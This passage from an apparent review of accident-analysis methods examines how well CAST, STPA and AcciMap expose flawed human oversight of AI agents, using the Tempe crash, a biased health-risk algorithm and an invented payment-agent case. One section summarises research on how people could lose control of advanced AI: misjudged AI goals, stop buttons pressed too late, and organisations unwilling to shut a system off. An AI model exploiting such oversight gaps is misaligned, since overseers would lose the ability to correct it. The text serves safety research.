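The third step matters most for a human supervisor. The analyst has to explain why approving the payment seemed right to the clerk at the time. "She did not notice the error" is a poor answer because it only describes the approval again. She believed the payment was ordinary because the agent was usually right and nothing in the window suggested otherwise, which leads the analyst to the missing amount. She did not open the invoice because, with three hundred payments in an eight-hour day, she had 96 seconds for each. That leads the analyst to the number of payments the manager set, and to the clerk's lack of authority to change it.

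Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion of a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, during a restart after maintenance. The operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot, did not respond to alarms and did not use the manual trip switches. According to Leveson, most accident reports would call these acts human failures without analyzing them further.

She explains most of them by what the operators knew. They had no training in starting up the plant, and the automatic control system, which was set up for normal operation, gave them little or no help. They expected alarms and pressure swings during a start-up. No instrument showed them how fast the temperature was rising, so they thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat. Like the plant's designers, they believed that the ethylbenzene they were using to warm the reactor could not react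 with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

Leveson writes that managers seem to have relied on the operators to notice anything strange and stop the process, without giving them the information and training to do so. Many companies now rely on the supervisors of AI agents in much the same way.

Poor training is one of the recognised sources of a wrong process model, so a hurried analyst could still write "inadequate training" and recommend a course, as many hospitals do. Leveson and Thomas give an example of what this would miss. Pilots at an Austrian university kept breaking the brake pedals in a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips slightly at the nose as it stops, but the simulator did not show this, so the pilots pressed harder and for longer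 than they needed to. Adding the missing feedback was a better remedy than punishing the pilots, training them or buying stronger pedals.

CAST also needs evidence about what people believed, which logs seldom contain. The official report on Moerdijk does not explain why the control system gave so little help during start-up. Leveson thinks investigators with her view of accidents could have asked the designers. If nobody asks in time, or if the people involved expect a prosecution, the analyst has to guess.

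### Tempe as a control problem

Stanton applied STAMP–CAST, his name for the model and the method together, to the Tempe crash. An analysis of this kind consists of a control structure and a closer study of the most important people in it. He sorts control flaws into three classes, and the NTSB's final report, which came out after his study, contains a likely example of each:

- **Controllers do not enforce a constraint,** for instance because they are poorly coordinated. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking instead of coordinating it with its own software.
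- **A command takes effect badly or late.** The one-second hold on braking fits here, though one could also put it in the class above, as a flaw in the software's decision rule.
- **Feedback is missing or inadequate.** Vasquez had no alert when the hold began, and Uber had nobody watching the cabin cameras.

An analyst using CAST would also have to explain why looking away seemed acceptable to Vasquez. The uneventful laps and the apparent lack of review of her recordings could both have strengthened that belief. Uber also had a poor process model, because it rarely checked on its drivers.

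The phone makes this explanation less convincing. Kroll and colleagues advise analysts to assume in general that the people who run a system act in good faith and judge as well as they can with the information they have. Vasquez may not deserve that assumption, but the analyst would still have more to investigate. "The driver must watch the road" is a safety constraint, and Uber enforced it with a rule, some dismissals and cameras that nobody watched. That finding would still be true even if Vasquez deserved punishment.

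### A health-risk algorithm and its doctors

Walsh and Schulker applied CAST to an AI algorithm that selected patients for a health system's programme of extra care. The programme was for people with complex needs, and its cost limited the number of places. Developers trained the algorithm on past insurance claims to predict each patient's future costs, which they used as a stand-in for medical need. The algorithm automatically enrolled patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation.

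A later analysis found that the Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score. Some groups use less of the medical care they need, so their claims understate how ill they are, and the algorithm had probably kept out Black patients who needed a place. Walsh and Schulker defined the loss as death or injury and the hazard as a failure to enrol high-risk patients. They then analysed four controllers:

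| Controller | Part in the loss | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect stand-in for need | They could not see how the model worked and had no feedback on how well it did in use |
| Machine-learning engineers | Chose the stand-in | They knew little of the medical and social context, had no better measure of need, and had no feedback from use |
| Algorithm | Did not enrol some patients with complex needs | It predicted future claims, not future needs |
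| Doctors | Did not enrol some patients with complex needs | The algorithm made some assignments automatically; the doctors trusted it and had a similar bias |

The doctors were the last humans in the decision chain, at least for the patients whom the algorithm referred to them. Walsh and Schulker found flaws in the control structure that no doctor could have fixed alone, though they do not excuse the doctors. The algorithm had a great deal of authority because it could enrol patients without a doctor. None of the three human groups could see the results of the algorithm's decisions. The administrators and doctors did not know how it assigned scores, and the engineers lacked the doctors' knowledge of patients.

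The study makes four recommendations:

1. Include medical experts and a diverse panel in designing and reviewing the algorithm.
2. Train it to predict a better measure of health, such as a patient's number of active chronic conditions.
3. Collect and publish anonymised results of its decisions, so that doctors, administrators and patients can see trends for whole groups.
4. Explore other ways of dividing the work between the algorithm and the doctors.

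For the last of these, the algorithm could recommend a decision, supply only a score, highlight a patient's risk factors or audit what the doctors decide. Walsh and Schulker warn that such designs would work only if the doctors did not share the algorithm's bias. Giving a supervisor more authority does not help if she is wrong in the same cases as the machine.

Kroll and colleagues write that the same algorithm's developers were explicitly concerned about bias. This suggests that greater awareness of bias would not have been enough without a measure of how ill the enrolled patients were.

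The study also shows how much a CAST can leave out. Walsh and Schulker give "trusted the model" as one of the doctors' reasons, but they don't explain why the doctors trusted it, and they cite no interviews. They also don't record how many referrals each doctor had to handle, or how quickly. Lack of time is one of the most common flaws in the design of oversight, and an analyst can complete all five steps of a CAST without considering it.

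Walsh and Schulker also looked for patterns in 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They chose cases in which an AI system had caused or nearly caused a tangible harm, and found seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and property damage, often because a system such as a vehicle failed to keep a minimum distance from something. People also commonly lost freedom, income or benefits when decision-support systems led to sanctions or withheld payments. None of these losses or hazards was specific to AI, though Walsh and Schulker think the unsafe control actions behind them may be. They did not count how often a human supervisor had contributed.

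### Looking for unsafe approvals before an accident

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, applies the same model to a system before an accident happens. The analyst identifies the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists the unsafe control actions, and works out the scenarios that could lead to each one. Since there has been no accident, the analyst can't blame the last person who acted or find a mistake obvious because the outcome is known.

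Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, list five parts that a full description of an unsafe control action needs: the controller, the command, the way in which it is unsafe, the circumstances, and the hazard. For example, the clerk (controller) gives (way) an approval (command) for a payment larger than the invoice (circumstances), so the company pays more than it owes (hazard). The table below works through the invented payment case and assumes that the clerk can also pause the agent and give a regular supplier a standing approval, which lets payments to that supplier through without a check.

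| Type | What the clerk does | Possible reason | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given when unsafe | Approves a payment larger than the invoice | The window does not show the amount | The amount, next to an image of the invoice |
| Withheld when needed | Does not pause the agent while it misreads a whole batch | Payments appear one at a time, so she sees no pattern | A warning when several amounts are unusually high |
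| Withheld when needed | Does not approve a correct, urgent payment | The window does not show due dates | A queue with urgent payments first |
| Too early | Approves a payment before reading the invoice | She has 96 seconds for each payment | A lower daily number |
| Too late | Rejects a payment after the bank has sent it | Payments go through if she has not answered within an hour | No payment without an answer |
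| Applied too long | Leaves a standing approval in force after the supplier's bank details change | Nothing tells her about the change | Standing approvals that lapse when details change |
| Stopped too soon | Restarts the agent before anyone has found a fault | Time spent paused counts against her daily number | Authority to keep it paused without penalty |

The $480,000 payment involved only the approval of an excessive amount and perhaps the hurried reading. The other rows describe accidents that have not happened, including one in which the clerk is too cautious and a supplier goes unpaid. Every entry in the last column is a change to the screen, the rules or the workload. An analyst could instead write "train the clerk" in each row, but training would be a poor response when the window does not show the amount.

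Leveson reports a test of STPA against HAZOP, an older method in which a team asks what would happen if a quantity such as flow departed from its intended value. Two expert teams separately analysed part of a fertiliser plant using only information from before it began operating, and neither knew of a costly incident that happened there later. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed the need to cut off a gas supply during a shutdown. Failure to cut it off had contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team anticipated the causes of the incident and also found hazards that the HAZOP had not adequately considered, including missing feedback and operators' wrong assumptions about the automation.

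This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to find flaws in oversight, but it covers only one plant, and Leveson invented the method. Her claims have become more cautious. The 2018 handbook states that STPA found everything the older methods found, and more, in all of the many evaluations so far. In 2026 she wrote that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP had been done, and that the published ones had weaknesses such as very simple test cases and inexperienced STPA teams.

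### STPA studies of AI systems

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems: an early-warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump, and image generators that artists used for storyboards. They found that the steps worked with some adaptation. In the sepsis case, they identified a hazard that testing the algorithm alone would have missed. Even if the warnings were acceptably accurate, a baby could die because a doctor trusted a wrong warning or misread a correct one. An analyst could trace such a death to a gap in the data, a weakness in the model, the doctor's misunderstanding of the alert, or more than one of these.

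*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to work out how people might lose control of advanced AI. It examines a simple loop in which a human controls a system that contains an AI. Many of its scenarios begin with a wrong process model. The human may overestimate what the AI can do and rely on it for tasks beyond its ability, or underestimate it and use safety measures designed for a weaker system. The human may also fail to notice that conditions have changed since the AI was trained, or be mistaken about the AI's goals.

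Speed is another problem, because a person who controls a much faster system may have no time to react and must predict what it will do, which is difficult with a complex AI. Barrett and colleagues therefore expect commands that are given at the wrong time, or that last for the wrong length of time, to be particularly hard to prevent. By this reasoning, a stop button could meet its specification and still be useless because the supervisor can't tell in time when to press it.

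Barrett and colleagues also describe supervisors who know they should act but do not. An organisation may depend so heavily on an AI system that nobody is willing to switch it off, or it may relax its rules after a quiet period because it mistakes luck for safety. An investigator who asked only whether the supervisor had the authority to stop the system would miss this flaw, because the supervisor had the authority but using it would have been too disruptive.

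These results are possibilities that researchers inferred from a diagram, so they do not show how often any of them happens. Barrett and colleagues do not claim that their framework is the best or that it finds every hazard. They cite a 2025 study by Simon Mylius, who found that STPA can identify causes that less structured analyses may miss. Rismani and colleagues note that none of their three systems was an AI agent.

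### Effort and the choice of boundary

Building a control structure takes time and knowledge, which Stanton counts among the main limitations of STAMP–CAST. For the insulin pump, Rismani met with two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. Any serious method would need some of this fact-finding. In the fertiliser study, the STPA team was also less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time. But the STPA team's experts had more than a decade's experience with the method, which a company investigating its first agent incident is unlikely to have.

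The analyst must also decide which controllers to include. Barrett and colleagues left managers and regulators out of their detailed study to keep it simple. With the same boundary, an analyst of the payment case would start at the clerk and work downwards. The analysis would include the missing amount but leave out the manager's three hundred payments a day. The boundary of a control structure therefore works like a stop rule, and an analyst can draw it just above the supervisor.

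Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' views affect the results, and that analysts are free to include social factors or leave them out. They suggest having several analysts work separately and compare their lists. Stanton adds that some human and organisational factors are hard to place in a control structure, and that relationships between organisations are not always hierarchical. For example, a company and the outside developer of its agent may each control something the other needs.

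### Learned behaviour and double roles

Leveson's account of software fits programs that people specify in advance. Such a program causes harm by doing what its developers intended in circumstances they had not considered, so the analyst looks for an error in the requirements. Nobody wrote a requirement for how the payment agent should read a smudged decimal point, because its behaviour came from training. Developers interviewed by Rismani and colleagues said they had little control over what a model learned, even though they chose its data and design. Kroll and colleagues ask whether STAMP's tools need to change for such systems, but don't answer the question.

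A constraint applies to the whole system, so the payment software could help enforce it by refusing any transfer larger than the matching purchase order, whatever the agent had learned. Unsafe control actions are harder to list for an agent with general tools, since it may give commands that nobody anticipated. The list may also go out of date. Rismani and colleagues found a type of loss scenario they consider unique to AI, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes a system's behaviour faster than the organisation changes its safeguards.

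An AI agent can also be a controller and a controlled process at once. The payment agent controls the payment system while the clerk controls the agent, and a diagram with several levels can easily show this. Roles are harder to diagram when they depend on how people use the system. The sepsis alert was supposed to support doctors, but Rismani and colleagues point out that if a hospital required them to use it, the alert would constrain and in effect control them. An analyst who put the doctor at the top of the diagram because of her job title would then overstate her authority.

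If everything in the clerk's window comes from the agent, the agent she is supposed to control is also her only source of information about it. An analyst can see this in a control structure by tracing each piece of feedback to its origin. An image of the original invoice would give the clerk a separate source.

### Passing the analysis

An STPA usually ends with new controls, and safety researchers disagree about whether these help. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents arise from complexity, which extra controls can increase. According to Kroll and colleagues, Leveson replies that a control can help if the analyst derives it from an explicit model of the system and checks it against that model. A redesign that removes the hazard is better still, because it reduces both risk and complexity. If a company added a human approver to an existing agent without analysing what the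 approver can see or do, that control would not meet Leveson's condition.

Kroll and colleagues recommend STAMP for AI but warn that people may assume that a system that passes the analysis is safe. The analysis is valid only within the boundary the analyst drew, and they think the danger of misplaced confidence grows as the analysis within that boundary becomes more detailed. A company could complete the table for the clerk, fix the problem in every row, and then cite her approval as proof that its payments are safe.

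To detect growing risk, Leveson recommends recording the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and watching for changes in them, which offers some protection. In the clerk's case, the assumptions would include the 96 seconds she has for each payment and the version of the model that runs the agent. If the manager raised the number of payments per day or the developer replaced the model, the company would have to go through the table again.

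## When the methods are tested on the same crash, what differs?

Analysts who follow the written procedures for AcciMap or CAST should look for causes beyond the last human involved, and those using CAST should also ask what that person could see. But people do not always use a method as its inventor intended, so researchers have applied several methods to one accident, or asked several people to use the same method, and compared the results. Two of the most detailed comparisons used the Tempe crash.

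### Eight methods and three raters

Stanton analysed the crash to choose a method for the Road Collision Investigation Project, a British trial of whether road crashes should be investigated as air, rail and sea accidents already are. He applied eight methods, including fault trees, HFACS, AcciMap and STAMP–CAST. The other four were the bow-tie diagram, which shows the causes of a hazardous event on one side and its consequences on the other; STEP, a timeline with a row for each actor; FRAM, which is used to examine how ordinary variations in performance combine; and EAST–BL, which maps the tasks, people and information in a system.

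Stanton and two other human-factors researchers, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker, then rated the methods on how many of Rasmussen's six levels each one covers and how many of seven "tenets" of accident causation it can represent. According to these tenets, accidents involve many factors, many actors, interactions between factors, poorly connected levels, bad communication and feedback, drift from safe to unsafe, and triggering events. The remaining criteria were methodological, such as evidence of reliability, and practical, such as how long an analysis takes. The table gives some of the ratings for the four best-known methods.

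| | Fault tree | HFACS | AcciMap | STAMP–CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels covered, out of 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Tenets covered, out of 7 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Evidence of reliability | High | Medium | Medium | "N/A" |
| Ease of use | Medium | High | High | Low |
| Time needed | Medium | Medium | Low | High |

AcciMap came first overall, and only AcciMap and STAMP–CAST covered every level. But the raters scored each method on what it explicitly guides an analyst to include, so a method can get a full score for including managers and regulators even though an analyst using it might not find out what those people did wrong. None of the criteria directly tests whether an analyst would notice that a supervisor lacked information or time, although the tenet about feedback comes close. Much of AcciMap's lead over STAMP–CAST comes from being quicker and easier to use, which is a good reason for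 a busy investigator to prefer it but little indication of which flaws it would uncover.

The score for tenets is also partly circular, because the tenets come from Rasmussen, who invented AcciMap. Stanton concedes that AcciMap's good result on them is "no surprise".

Only three people rated the methods, and the published tables give one rating for each method, so readers cannot tell where the three disagreed. The raters were judging their own analyses. They also had a stake in EAST–BL, because Stanton had helped to create it and all three had written a book about the approach behind it. EAST–BL was not rated best, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but researchers may still find a method easy because they have used it for years.

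The raters also had to rely on the NTSB's preliminary report, though Stanton thought later details were unlikely to change the comparison. That is reasonable for judging how easy the methods are to use, but less so for judging what each can find. For example, his STAMP–CAST analysis found mainly failures of control rather than feedback, but the NTSB's final report described managers who rarely looked at the recordings of their drivers, which is a failure of feedback.

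### Thirty analysts, twice

A method is more useful if two people who apply it to the same accident reach similar results. Hulme and colleagues, in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), tested for this consistency with 30 people who worked in safety or human factors. The participants used AcciMap, STAMP–CAST and AcciNet. AcciNet, a newer method that Salmon, Hulme and colleagues had presented in *The Accident Network (AcciNet)*, attaches contributory factors to the tasks that people and machines perform.

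The tests took place at workshops in Queensland in October and November 2020. For each method, participants had some training, spent half an hour practising on the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, and then analysed the Tempe crash alone for an hour under exam conditions. They repeated all of this four weeks later. Across three methods and two sessions, the 30 participants produced 180 hours of analysis. The researchers made 360 comparisons: 90 between a person's earlier and later attempts, and 270 between different people, using the later attempts of ten of the more experienced participants.

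The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of one analyst's choices that another analyst also made. Suppose two analysts of the invented $480,000 payment each draw 20 of 100 possible arrows between contributory factors, and 12 arrows appear in both sets. The hit rate is 12 out of 20, or 0.60.

One could also count the 72 arrows that neither of them drew, which would make them agree on 84 of the 100. That figure is flattering, because two people who each drew 20 arrows at random would agree on about 68. The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four kinds of result and corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

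MCC = (H × C − F × M) / √[(H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M)]

Here H is the number of hits (12), C is the number of arrows neither analyst drew (72), and F and M are the numbers of arrows that each analyst drew alone (8 each). The coefficient is (864 − 64) / 1,600, or 0.50.

| | AcciMap | STAMP–CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate between analysts, placing the factors | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Hit rate between analysts, linking or classifying the factors | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
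| Hit rate between analysts, both tasks | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Matthews correlation between analysts | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Matthews correlation, same analyst a month apart | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The figures comparing different analysts are medians, and those in the last row are means. Hulme and colleagues had set 0.80 as an acceptable hit rate, and none of the methods reached it. STAMP–CAST scored highest when different analysts were compared, but the three methods scored almost the same when people repeated their own work.

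AcciMap's weak point was the links. A typical pair of analysts had only about a quarter of their links in common. Only four of the 30 analysts drew links that reasonably matched the ones they had drawn a month before.

This is a serious weakness for anyone using AcciMap to judge oversight. Two analysts can both write "driver worked alone" and "driver watched a show" on their maps. If only one draws an arrow between them, the watching appears on that map as partly a result of how Uber designed the job, and on the other as a separate failing by Vasquez. HPOG's rule that every chain must reach the organisational level is only as dependable as the arrows in the chain.

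### How much better is STAMP–CAST?

Much of STAMP–CAST's advantage in this test may come from the materials. Its users received a finished control structure, with 14 control and feedback mechanisms filled in, and had 17 contributory factors to assign to them. AcciMap's users had 37 factors and had to draw the connections themselves. The hit rates were 0.61 and 0.57 for placing the factors, the most similar step in the two methods. Nearly all of the gap comes from the other task, in which STAMP–CAST users classified control flaws from a set list while AcciMap users could draw almost any connection.

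Hulme and colleagues acknowledge that agreement would have been lower if people had built their own control structures. In a real investigation they would have to build their own, and they might draw the boundary in different places.

The comparison between analysts also rests on ten people, who form 45 pairs. The researchers counted each pair in both directions to get 90 comparisons for each method. Those comparisons are not independent, so the difference between the methods is less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests.

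Inexperience with the methods may have lowered all the scores. Of the participants, whom the researchers describe as expert analysts, 18 rated their knowledge of accident analysis as medium or high, but only eight rated their knowledge of AcciMap that highly, and only two their knowledge of STAMP–CAST. Specialists might agree more closely, or they might split into schools of thought.

### The analysts did not have to find the causes

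The researchers gave every analyst the list of contributory factors, so nobody in the study had to discover a cause. This is the study's most important limitation for the question of oversight. The researchers wanted to separate the effect of the methods from differences in how well people read an accident report, which was sensible for testing whether people sort causes in the same way.

If the same test were run on the payment case and the list included "approval window did not show the amount", every analyst would start with the main flaw in front of them. They might disagree about whether it belonged with the clerk's feedback or with the designer's decisions, but none would miss it. If the list left it out, no analyst could find it with any method, and they could all agree completely on an analysis that blamed the clerk.

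So the test measures where people put causes they already have. A method would score no higher for prompting an analyst to ask for a screenshot of the approval window.

Analysts can agree perfectly and still be wrong, as they might if a method told them all to write "human error" and stop. Hulme had tested accuracy two years earlier, using much the same procedure. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (2021) compared practitioners' analyses with one by experts, and found that AcciMap, STAMP–CAST and AcciNet did about equally well and that none was satisfactory. Because the expert analysis was the standard, a participant who noticed something the experts had missed would lose marks for it.

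### When analysts work from the record

Other comparisons come closer to testing which causes analysts find with each method, because the analysts chose the causes themselves. Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018), in *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, compared four studies of the loss of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. The causal factors overlapped by 38 per cent between the two studies that used AcciMap, by 65 per cent between the two that used STAMP, and by as little as 8 per cent between an AcciMap study and a STAMP study.

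The gap between 65 and 38 is in the same direction as the Queensland result, and here nobody had supplied a list. But it comes from only one pair of studies for each method, so one careful team and one hasty team using AcciMap would be enough to produce it.

The 8 per cent is more striking because, taken at face value, it means that the choice of method changed nearly the whole list of causes. Some of the difference could be wording. "Clerk approved the payment" on an AcciMap and "clerk had no feedback on the amount" in a STAMP analysis would count as different factors even if both analysts understood the case the same way. The wording still matters, because a reader of the second version would know what to fix. Filho and colleagues also found that the recommendations in the STAMP studies were more varied and spread over several levels, while those in the AcciMap studies tended to concern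 the system as a whole.

These results were available in December 2018, three months before Stanton's report rated the evidence of reliability as "Medium" for AcciMap and "N/A" for STAMP–CAST. Stanton, Salmon and Walker deserve some credit for later taking part in the Queensland study and publishing a result that went against their earlier recommendation.

Agreement may also depend on the organisational level of the factors being analysed. Hulme and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Igene, Johnson and Long, in which three teams separately made AcciMaps in healthcare. The teams identified factors among front-line staff and processes more consistently than factors in the organisation above them, and they drew 15, 31 and 21 links. If this pattern is general, teams will agree more often on the supervisor's lapse than on the organisational decision that made it likely.

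Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, looked at what each method requires an analyst to record. They studied a train derailment at Grayrigg, in the north of England, which killed one passenger in February 2007. A set of points had come apart. Five days earlier, a track manager who had volunteered to do a routine inspection forgot to check them. Much like the clerk, he was the last human, a person whose check should have caught a fault he had not caused. He was also short of time, because the railway had restricted access to the track and had few staff available.

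Underwood and Waterson analysed the derailment with AcciMap, STAMP and the ATSB's version of the Swiss cheese model. With all three, they traced the causes beyond the forgotten inspection to the limits on inspection time and the way the company managed maintenance. That is encouraging, but Britain's rail accident investigators had already identified these causes in the long report that the analysis drew on. With a less detailed report, the results might have differed more between methods.

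The methods did differ over feedback. Neither the AcciMap nor the ATSB chart included the effect of missing feedback on managers' decisions, whereas an analyst using STAMP has to document it. Underwood and Waterson warn that, without explicit instructions, such information "may remain uncollected", though they add that an AcciMap analyst could fill the gap with Rasmussen and Svedung's InfoMap. This difference is some of the best comparative evidence on oversight design, since a missing piece of information misled the clerk.

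STAMP took about twice as long as either of the other methods and produced several documents instead of one chart. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst, because Underwood carried out the STAMP and ATSB analyses and Waterson made the AcciMap, although each reviewed the other's work. They judged AcciMap to have low reliability and the other two methods moderate reliability, but had not tested this.

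Underwood and Waterson recommended no single method and concluded that the Swiss cheese model was still a viable choice, so their study does not support Stanton, who cites it among those that found AcciMap superior. He also cites a 2012 comparison of AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP in led outdoor activities. Salmon led that study and was one of Stanton's three raters, so its result is not independent of Stanton's.

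### Finding what one looks for

An overlap of 8 per cent is consistent with the argument of *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), a review of eight accident-investigation manuals by Lundberg and colleagues. They found that every manual relied on a complex linear model of accidents, the category in which Hollnagel placed the Swiss cheese model. Investigators then find the kinds of cause that the model leads them to expect, and the organisation fixes the causes they find.

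An investigator who follows such a manual after the $480,000 payment may look for a failed check, find the clerk's, and add another approver to strengthen it. Likewise, someone who uses a systems method to draw a control structure expects missing feedback and will probably find some, even if the supervisor saw everything and did not care. Critics who suspect that systems methods excuse careless people would want a test for this error too, but none of the comparisons above includes an accident that the researchers knew to be mainly the supervisor's fault.

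### An experiment with known flaws

A better experiment would use cases in which the researchers already know what, if anything, is wrong with the oversight. They could write files on invented accidents and plant a flaw in some, such as a payment amount missing from the approval window or a quota that leaves the clerk no time to read. In the others, the oversight would be sound. The clerk would know the agent's weaknesses and have only twenty payments a day to review, and the window would show the amount in large type, but she would approve the bad payment without looking. If an analyst blamed the window's design for one of these accidents, the researchers would count that as a false alarm.

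The analysts should also have to ask for evidence. They might start with only the log of the clerk's clicks and a summary of the loss, and get the screenshot, the daily quota or an interview with the clerk only on request. The researchers could then see whether a method leads analysts to seek the relevant evidence, which they can't see if they give the analysts a ready-made list of factors.

Analysts would be randomly assigned to use the five whys, HFACS, AcciMap or CAST, with equal training and time for each. Two more groups would be useful. One would use no method, to show how much analysts find unaided. The other would receive only Passi and Singh's four conditions, turned into questions. If that group found as many flaws as the CAST group, the benefit would come from the questions, and a small company could skip drawing a control structure.

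Judges who did not know which method each analyst had used would score the reports. They would count the planted flaws that the analyst found and the flaws that the analyst reported but that were not there. They should score the recommendations separately.

Such an experiment would need to be large. Suppose analysts find a planted flaw 40 per cent of the time with one method and 60 per cent of the time with another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need nearly 100 analysts for each method, or almost 600 for the six groups. Planting several flaws in each file would reduce the number somewhat. Leveson's comparison of STPA with HAZOP took the right approach but used only one team for each method.

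Language models could make a trial of this size affordable. In 2023 Hulme and colleagues suggested that a model might propose causal links to a human analyst, but they described the idea as still untested. A model could also be the analyst and apply each method to the same file a hundred times. The files would have to be new, since a model's training data may include a great deal about Tempe. The results would help a company decide which method to give a model that investigates its incidents. They would be weaker evidence about human investigators, who may know the clerk or work for the manager who set her quota.

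## Can the supervisor's causal share be calculated?

An AcciMap can show that the agent's misreading and the clerk's approval both led to the $480,000 loss, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. Computer scientists and engineers have proposed measures for this. Some score each party's contribution to one known event, while others average a person's contribution over many decisions.

### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

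Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an "actual cause" includes causes that the but-for test misses. The analyst first writes a structural causal model, a list of variables, such as whether the clerk approved the payment, with equations showing how they depend on one another. Roughly, an act is an actual cause of a harm if both happened and some change to the other variables would make the harm depend on the act. The definition excludes changes that introduce a causal route that was not active in the real event.

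*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) turns this definition into a score. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make it decisive. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five voters would have to switch sides before any remaining vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive and scores 1.

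The table applies the score to a bad payment that every clerk involved has approved.

| Arrangement | Other changes needed (k) | Each clerk's score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clerk must approve | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two clerks must both approve | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either of two clerks can release the money | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Any of ten clerks can release the money | 9 | 1/10 | 1 |

With one clerk, the agent's act and the clerk's approval were both necessary, so the measure scores them equally. The scores add up to more than 1, so they are not shares. With two clerks, requiring both approvals is safer because either clerk can stop a bad payment, but it doubles each clerk's score compared with requiring only one. A company could therefore lower its clerks' scores by weakening this safeguard.

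*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) states that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. This match is a reason to expect people to find the scores natural, but it doesn't help an investigator who suspects that people blame the wrong party.

### One payment, two models

The scores depend on how the analyst writes the model. Suppose again that the reject button had broken. In a simple model, the money leaves if she approves or if the button is broken. Both were true, so each becomes decisive once the other is removed, and each scores 1/2. This improves on the but-for test, which counts neither as a cause.

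A more detailed model also records that the money left through her approval and that no rejection failed, since she never attempted one. If the analyst holds fixed the fact that no rejection failed and changes only her click, the money stays. Her score rises to 1 and the button's falls to 0, although the broken button is the flaw that an inquiry into oversight would most want to find.

The analyst could object that this calculation includes an absurd case, in which a rejection works even though the button is broken. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same difficulty using two children throwing rocks at a bottle, and they allow the analyst to exclude such combinations. The clerk's score then goes back to 1/2. The definition of a cause has also changed. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) compares three versions and shows that the newest is the strictest.

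### What the clerk could have known

Chockler and Halpern define a second score, the degree of blame, which accounts for what a person knew before acting. It is the average of her degree of responsibility over all the situations she thought possible, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

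Suppose the clerk believed that 1 in 100 of the agent's payments was wrong. As far as she knew, approving this one had a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss, so her degree of blame is 0.01. If the window had shown $480,000, she would have been almost certain that the payment was wrong, and her degree of blame would have been close to 1. Her degree of responsibility is 1 either way. The difference in blame comes entirely from the design of the window, so comparing the two figures is a fairly direct way to show that a supervisor lacked information.

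The result still depends on a judgement about what the clerk ought to have known. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who does not know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame is 0 given what he believed, but a lawyer could argue that he should have known of the danger and checked. Someone could likewise argue that the clerk should have opened the invoice, and accepting that argument would raise her score to nearly 1. The formula cannot show whether 96 seconds per payment gave her enough time to open it.

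The degree of blame does not measure moral blame because it leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge. A driver watching a show and a driver recording an event for her employer would get the same score if both thought the road was probably clear.

### Power to prevent the harm

Another weakness of the degree of responsibility is that it considers only the easiest way for each party to become decisive. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises it for ignoring how many ways each party could become decisive. Suppose a payment stops only if the manager freezes the queue and at least one of two clerks objects. If nobody acts, all three score 1/2, although the payment cannot be stopped without the manager. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, gives the manager 2/3 and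 each clerk 1/6.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) combines the Shapley value with probabilities. The analyst first imagines every party doing its best to prevent the harm. The analyst then replaces each party's imagined action with its real one, one party at a time, and records how much each change raises the chance of harm. A party's score is its average increase over every possible order. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars collide on a snowy road after neither brakes. Braking would have stopped the first car with a probability of 0.8 and the second with a probability of 0.4. The first car scores 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first had more power to prevent the crash. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked.

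This method can rank an AI and its supervisor when both acts were necessary. Suppose the AI could have refrained, and the supervisor could have stopped it with probability p. The analyst starts with both acting properly and switches each to what they actually did, one at a time. If the analyst switches the supervisor first, the chance of harm does not rise, because the AI is still refraining. If the analyst switches her second, it rises by p. Her score is the average of 0 and p, which is p/2, and the AI's is 1 − p/2.

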